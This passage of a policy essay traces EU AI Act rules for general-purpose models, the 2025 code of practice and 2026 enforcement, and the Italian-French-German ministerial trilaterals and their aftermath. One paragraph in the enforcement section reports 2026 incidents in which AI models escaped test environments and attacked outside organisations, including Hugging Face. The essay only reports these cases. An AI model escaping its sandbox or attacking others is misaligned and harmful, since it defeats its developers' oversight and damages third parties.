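| Rules for systems, not for models | Legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| No second tier | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| A compulsory model card | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | A voluntary code of practice that helps developers meet legal duties |
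| A body that could check model cards | An AI Office in the Commission that can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale |
| A way for companies to report breaches | Reporting channels for companies that build on models, whistleblowers and the public |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |
| European standards | Developers can rely on the code of practice until such standards exist |

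The governments lost on the main principle and on the second tier. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer must test it (including by red-teaming), reduce the systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. In late 2023 probably only a handful of models, including GPT-4, exceeded the threshold, so the second tier at first did not apply to the companies the governments were trying to protect.

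The three governments got more of what they wanted on documentation and timing. The required documentation covers much of the contents they proposed for model cards, although part of it goes only to the authorities and to companies that use the model. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Commission, the AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers these as a first step. That year resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that the power to fine took effect on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had broken the rules.

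### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, the closest equivalent in the final rules to the model card. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, and developers that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way. This arrangement limits self-regulation to the choice of how to comply, which makes it clearer than the one in the joint paper.

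Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies at the centre of the 2023 dispute, which accepted the code before the duties began. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 companies, including Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

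Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The three governments had made much the same complaint about the draft law, but by 2025 an American company was making it, while the European start-ups signed. Their signatures make the warning that the Act could kill Mistral look exaggerated, though they don't prove that the rules are easy to follow, since signing reduces paperwork for companies that have to comply anyway.

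### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to reduce risks and impose the fines described above, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Critics said the joint paper lacked these outside checks. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk applications to December 2027 or later. As a result, the rules on models, which the three governments opposed, took effect before many of the rules on applications, which they preferred.

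The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their official title suggested and included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In an open letter to EU leaders that autumn, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and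 other signatories warned that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents in October and asked for more detail in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

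The AI Act may not cover what happened, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The joint paper would have given the Commission even less basis to act, because the three governments had placed the risk in the application of AI. These models attacked outside organisations during their developers' own tests, without any customer having applied them.

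## The Meudon meeting of April 2024 and what followed, to December 2026

The ministers had planned their third meeting for January 2024 but held it on 8 April, at Hangar Y, a former airship hangar in Meudon. By then there was little left to negotiate on the AI Act, because the governments had approved the text in February and Parliament in March. The ministers were looking ahead to the next Commission, due after the European elections in June, and to the agenda that heads of government were preparing for 2024 to 2029. Le Maire opened by complaining that everybody in the world had an economic strategy "except for Europe", according to Science|Business' *France, Germany, Italy call for single EU industrial strategy* (2024).

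### Requests to the next Commission

Above all, the ministers wanted less red tape. The Commission had promised to cut companies' reporting duties by 25%, and they asked it to go "way beyond" that in their joint press release, the French Ministry of Economy's *France, Italy and Germany call to foster the development* (2024). They also wanted EU law to recognise a new class of company, with 250 to 500 employees, and give it the exemptions that smaller firms already have. All three ministers endorsed this proposal, although De La Feld (2024), in *"Unlocking the potential" of EU companies*, presents it as Le Maire's. Le Maire separately proposed an "omnibus directive", a single law that amends several others.

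The ministers asked for faster approval of state aid, more multi-country projects and progress on the Capital Markets Union, a long-running attempt to make it easier to invest across borders within the EU.

The ministers mentioned AI once, in a passage on EU funding. They listed it, "from chips to computing capacity and large models", with quantum computing and cybersecurity among the technologies that the EU might pay for. The money was to come from new "own resources", revenue that goes straight into the EU budget, but the EU did not yet have this revenue and would first use it to repay its pandemic recovery debt. The ministers named no amount and did not mention the AI Act or foundation models.

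AI received far less attention at Meudon than in Rome, where it had been the main subject. Meudon's broader theme left less room for any one technology. The ministers' earlier interest in AI had probably also owed a good deal to the AI Act negotiations, which were now over.

The ministers disagreed about public procurement. Le Maire wanted to reserve half of each tender for European production, citing offshore wind farms as an example. Habeck preferred social and environmental criteria, and would consider "made in Europe" requirements only for critical infrastructure in fields such as security, defence and energy. Urso told reporters that Italy was "rather neutral" about the instruments, though De La Feld reported that he was open to giving European companies an advantage in tenders. France and Germany had disagreed in much the same way over cloud services.

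### Le Maire's AI community

According to Science|Business, Le Maire also suggested a "European artificial intelligence community", in which countries would share their AI resources to become more productive. His model was the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries founded in 1951. They placed their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could make decisions binding on governments and companies and financed itself through a levy on production.

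Taken literally, this was the most ambitious idea on AI that any of the three put forward in the series. A body of that kind could have bought computing power for several countries at once and decided who used it, which no government in the trilateral could do alone. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because the six founders already produced the coal and steel they wanted to manage, whereas European countries import most of their AI chips and many of the models they use. A levy on European AI production would have raised very little in 2024.

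It is unclear how literally Le Maire meant it. Science|Business reported only a brief mention, with no members, budget or powers. The idea does not appear in the joint text or in Urso's later declarations with his French and German colleagues.

### The end of the original trio

The ministers announced a fourth meeting for October or November 2024 in Germany, probably on aerospace and defence. It almost certainly did not take place as planned. Le Maire left office on 21 September 2024, when Michel Barnier formed a new French government, and the German coalition collapsed on 6 November. Urso and Habeck held a two-country forum in Berlin on 25 November. They described it as the first under a German-Italian action plan and did not mention a French colleague or the trilateral, according to BMWK (2024).

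Habeck stayed until 6 May 2025, when Friedrich Merz became chancellor and Katherina Reiche took over the ministry, now called the BMWE. Since then, Urso has been the only one of the three ministers still in office. In France, the economy ministry eventually went to Roland Lescure, who as industry minister in 2023 had argued for separate raw materials targets.

The trilateral format continued after changes of minister in one area, critical raw materials, which was the only subject for which the ministers had set up a working group. In March 2026, Urso and the French industry minister, Sébastien Martin, still referred to a "Trilateral framework together with Germany" for these materials.

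### Italy's G7 meetings

Urso had promised in Rome to take the same subjects to the G7, and he did so in part. Italy hosted the group's industry and technology ministers in Verona in March 2024 and again in Rome on 10 October, with Urso as chair. At the October meeting, the ministers welcomed a report on what helps and hinders companies, especially small ones, in adopting AI, according to the G7 (2024) statement. They also agreed on priorities for joint semiconductor research.

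The most concrete AI project was an "AI Hub for Sustainable Development", which Italy was designing with the United Nations Development Programme to support AI in African countries. It fitted Italy's Africa policy, the Mattei Plan, and had little to do with European competitiveness. The October statement does not mention other topics from the Rome meeting, such as venture capital, cloud data and the regulation of general-purpose AI.

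### Pairs of ministers and a wider group

After Meudon, most of the cooperation was bilateral, and AI was slow to become part of it. At the November 2024 forum, Habeck and Urso mainly discussed cars and energy-intensive industries. A working group on digitalisation had looked at how to speed up adoption of new technologies, but the ministers did not name AI. At the Italian-German summit in Rome on 23 January 2026, the two governments signed agreements on raw materials and start-ups, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy-Germany, a strategic industrial partnership for Europe's revitalization*.

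AI returned mostly through a planned Important Project of Common European Interest, or IPCEI. This is the EU's main procedure for the kind of multi-country project that the ministers had wanted to simplify in Rome. Three declarations in 2026 concern an AI project of this kind:

- In March, Martin and Urso made partnerships on AI a priority for the year, in *A Shared Agenda for Industry and Competitiveness in Europe* (2026).
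- In July, France and Germany listed industrial AI among the fields of their IPCEI cooperation, in a declaration published by the Bundeskanzler (2026), the German chancellor.
- In November, at their third forum in Berlin, Italy and Germany promised closer cooperation on IPCEIs for industrial AI, microelectronics and computing infrastructure, according to Italian Network's *IMPRESE ITALIANE NEL MONDO* (2026).

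The three pairs include every pairing of Italy, France and Germany. The three countries could have made the same commitment in one trilateral statement, which suggests that they had lost interest in using the trilateral format for AI. The meaning of "AI" had also narrowed to AI in factories and products, whereas the ministers in Rome had wanted European foundation models as well.

Urso met Lescure and Martin on the sidelines of a French-Italian summit in June 2026. They discussed cars, household appliances and fashion rather than AI, though Urso mentioned "new digital technologies", as Italian Network reported.

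The fullest successor to the Rome statement came from the Friends of Industry, a group of EU industry ministers who hold a yearly conference. Germany hosted the eighth in Berlin on 3 November 2025. Eighteen countries, including Italy, France and Germany, signed the Council of the EU's *Berlin Declaration by the Friends of Industry* (2025), which has a chapter on AI. The signatories asked for an "innovation-friendly implementation of the AI Act", investment in AI and cloud infrastructure, and better protection against foreign laws that reach European data. All three requests closely resemble those in the Rome statement.

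On general-purpose AI, the signatories asked for guidelines that clearly separate the duties of AI providers from those of the manufacturers that use their products. In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany had tried to avoid imposing any legal duties on providers of these models. Two years later they accepted that providers had such duties, but worried about how much of the work would fall on manufacturers. This position is closer to what the German chambers of commerce wanted in 2023 than to that year's joint paper.

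The nearest thing to a new trilateral took place in Brussels on 24 September 2026. Urso met the French and German industry ministers around a meeting of the EU's Competitiveness Council and called for a "common front" on reforms to support companies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. The agency's report does not mention AI. The disagreement from Meudon was evidently still open. When a journalist asked whether Italy was closer to Germany than to France on "made in Europe" rules, Urso answered that Europe needed an "inclusive and balanced" approach to its partners.

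Companies from the three countries also have their own trilateral forum. They met in Berlin in November 2026 and called for investment, competitively priced energy and trade defence to stop deindustrialisation, according to Eunews' *Industria europea, le imprese di Italia, Germania e Francia chiedono una svolta* (2026).

### What became of the Rome requests

The language-technology consortium now exists and is the clearest case of a request from the Rome meeting that was fulfilled. But the ministers had only "welcomed and supported" an effort already under way, and because Germany was not a member in 2025, the consortium is hard to present as a joint achievement of the three countries.

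The EU's **cloud certification** scheme moved away from the French position. In March 2024, shortly before the Meudon meeting, a new draft dropped the headquarters rule for the highest level, and the EU had still not adopted the scheme at the start of 2026. The Friends of Industry asked again in 2025 for protection against foreign laws, which suggests that the three governments had not got what they wanted. The Netherlands, which had led the opposition to the headquarters rule, was also able to sign that request because the wording, like that of the Rome statement, does not specify what the protection should be.

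Venture capital is still scarce. At Meudon, the ministers pointed to the European Tech Champions Initiative, which puts public money into large venture funds that back growing companies. Germany, France, Italy and other partners had launched it in February 2023, before the first trilateral. Three years later, Martin and Urso were still complaining of an "insufficient capital market" and a lack of private funding for innovation. They backed a "28th regime", an optional company form that would be the same in every member state, so that a start-up would not face 27 sets of company law. Both this and a European Competitiveness Fund were still proposals in September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026).

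Progress on **simpler multi-country projects** was mixed. The German ministry planned to fund the AI project only if its budget allowed and the Commission approved (BMWE, 2025), so the two-stage process that the ministers had complained about in Rome was still in place. Germany asked companies and research institutes for ideas by 21 January 2026 and offered over €1 billion, according to Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry*. Foundation models were among the eligible topics. But a company applying alone needed a project worth more than €50 million, and a group generally needed one worth more than €20 million. Few start-ups could meet the first condition, so most would have to join a larger partner, even though the Rome statement had given start-ups as the reason for simplifying these projects.

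The EU has moved furthest on **simpler rules**. The Commission began proposing omnibus laws in 2025, and in November it published a digital omnibus with changes to the AI Act. It proposed to delay the duties for high-risk AI, mainly because the technical standards companies need were late, and to extend some of the Act's relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The EU has since adopted the delay.

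Le Maire's omnibus directive and the new company class from Meudon look like forerunners of this, but their influence is doubtful. European industry had already asked for an omnibus in the Antwerp Declaration of February 2024, which the ministers cited at Meudon, and by 2025 many more governments wanted simplification. An undated draft by the Friends of Industry (2026) asks for "realistic implementing deadlines for industrial AI" and warns that excessive requirements will drive innovative companies out of the EU. The draft names only Germany as a signatory and has placeholders for the others, so it is better evidence of German thinking than of an agreed position.

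**Computing capacity** has received the most political attention. On 9 April 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan (*Piano d'azione per il continente dell'IA*), which aims to make the EU a world leader in AI. The plan includes "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, where European developers could train very large models. The Commission first planned up to five and has since raised the number. The gigafactories go well beyond the "facilitated access" to computing that the ministers had supported in Rome, and they come closest to the ministers' request that the EU put AI at the core of its industrial policy.

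Nothing in the record shows that the trilateral prompted the plan. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested and which it received in September 2024, is a much more likely influence. Urso often cites the report and has never been satisfied with the response to it. Prima Pagina News' *Industria, Urso* (2025) reported that he told the 2025 Friends of Industry conference that "nothing has happened in Europe" in the year since the report. He was exaggerating, since the action plan was then seven months old. But a plan does not by itself provide computing centres, and he was right to want faster progress.

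### Urso on AI in 2025 and 2026

Urso has continued to call for both safety and speed in AI. At the AI summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, he said he wanted AI to be "at the service of man, safe and inclusive", and supported Macron's idea of a European "third way" between the United States and China, according to Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025). By November he was emphasising the need for Europe to move faster on AI and quantum technology.

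In September 2026, speaking in Brussels about a planned second Chips Act, Urso said he wanted Europe to depend less on others for the advanced technologies needed to develop AI, according to Teleborsa's *Da revisione ETS a Chips Act* (2026). But he thought investment should go first to fields where Europe is already strong, such as power electronics and silicon carbide. These chips are useful in electric cars and energy systems, not for training AI models. His second group of priorities, which included chip design and advanced packaging, is more relevant to AI.

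On 19 June 2026, at a conference on AI ethics and governance in his ministry, Urso recalled the Rome meeting. He said that Italy, Germany and France had held a trilateral "in this very room" in 2024 and that "we steered the European Commission towards creating the European regulation on artificial intelligence" there, as Radiocor quoted him in Italian.

Urso's ministry, MIMIT, lists the meeting under 30 October 2023, so the date given is wrong. The 2024 trilateral was in Meudon, where the ministers hardly discussed AI.

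Urso's larger claim does not hold up either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (*Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*), a year and a half before he became a minister. When the three ministers met in Rome, Parliament and the governments were already negotiating the final text. Urso may have meant that they influenced the Act's final form, but three weeks after the Rome meeting the three governments asked for foundation models to be left out of its binding rules, and they lost. Urso added that the purpose of the rules was to put "man at the centre". That fairly describes the Act and his speech at Bletchley Park, but the Rome statement was about companies.

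In the same speech, Urso said the government had put more than €1 billion into Italian start-ups through Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, the state development bank, to help close the gap with the United States. The three ministers had called for investment by such banks at their press conference in Rome, so Italy at least acted on that call at home.

On 2 December 2026, Urso returned to Paris to represent Meloni at the first "Tech Creators" summit. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted it at the Élysée for a coalition launched by eight large European industrial groups. The companies want to mobilise public and private investment in semiconductors, computing infrastructure and industrial uses of AI, according to Aise's *Urso a Parigi e Bruxelles per il "Tech Creators"*. Much of this agenda would have fitted the Rome meeting, but companies formed this coalition and heads of government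 called the summit. The Italian participants included Leonardo and STMicroelectronics, which had both been listed for the first trilateral in Berlin.
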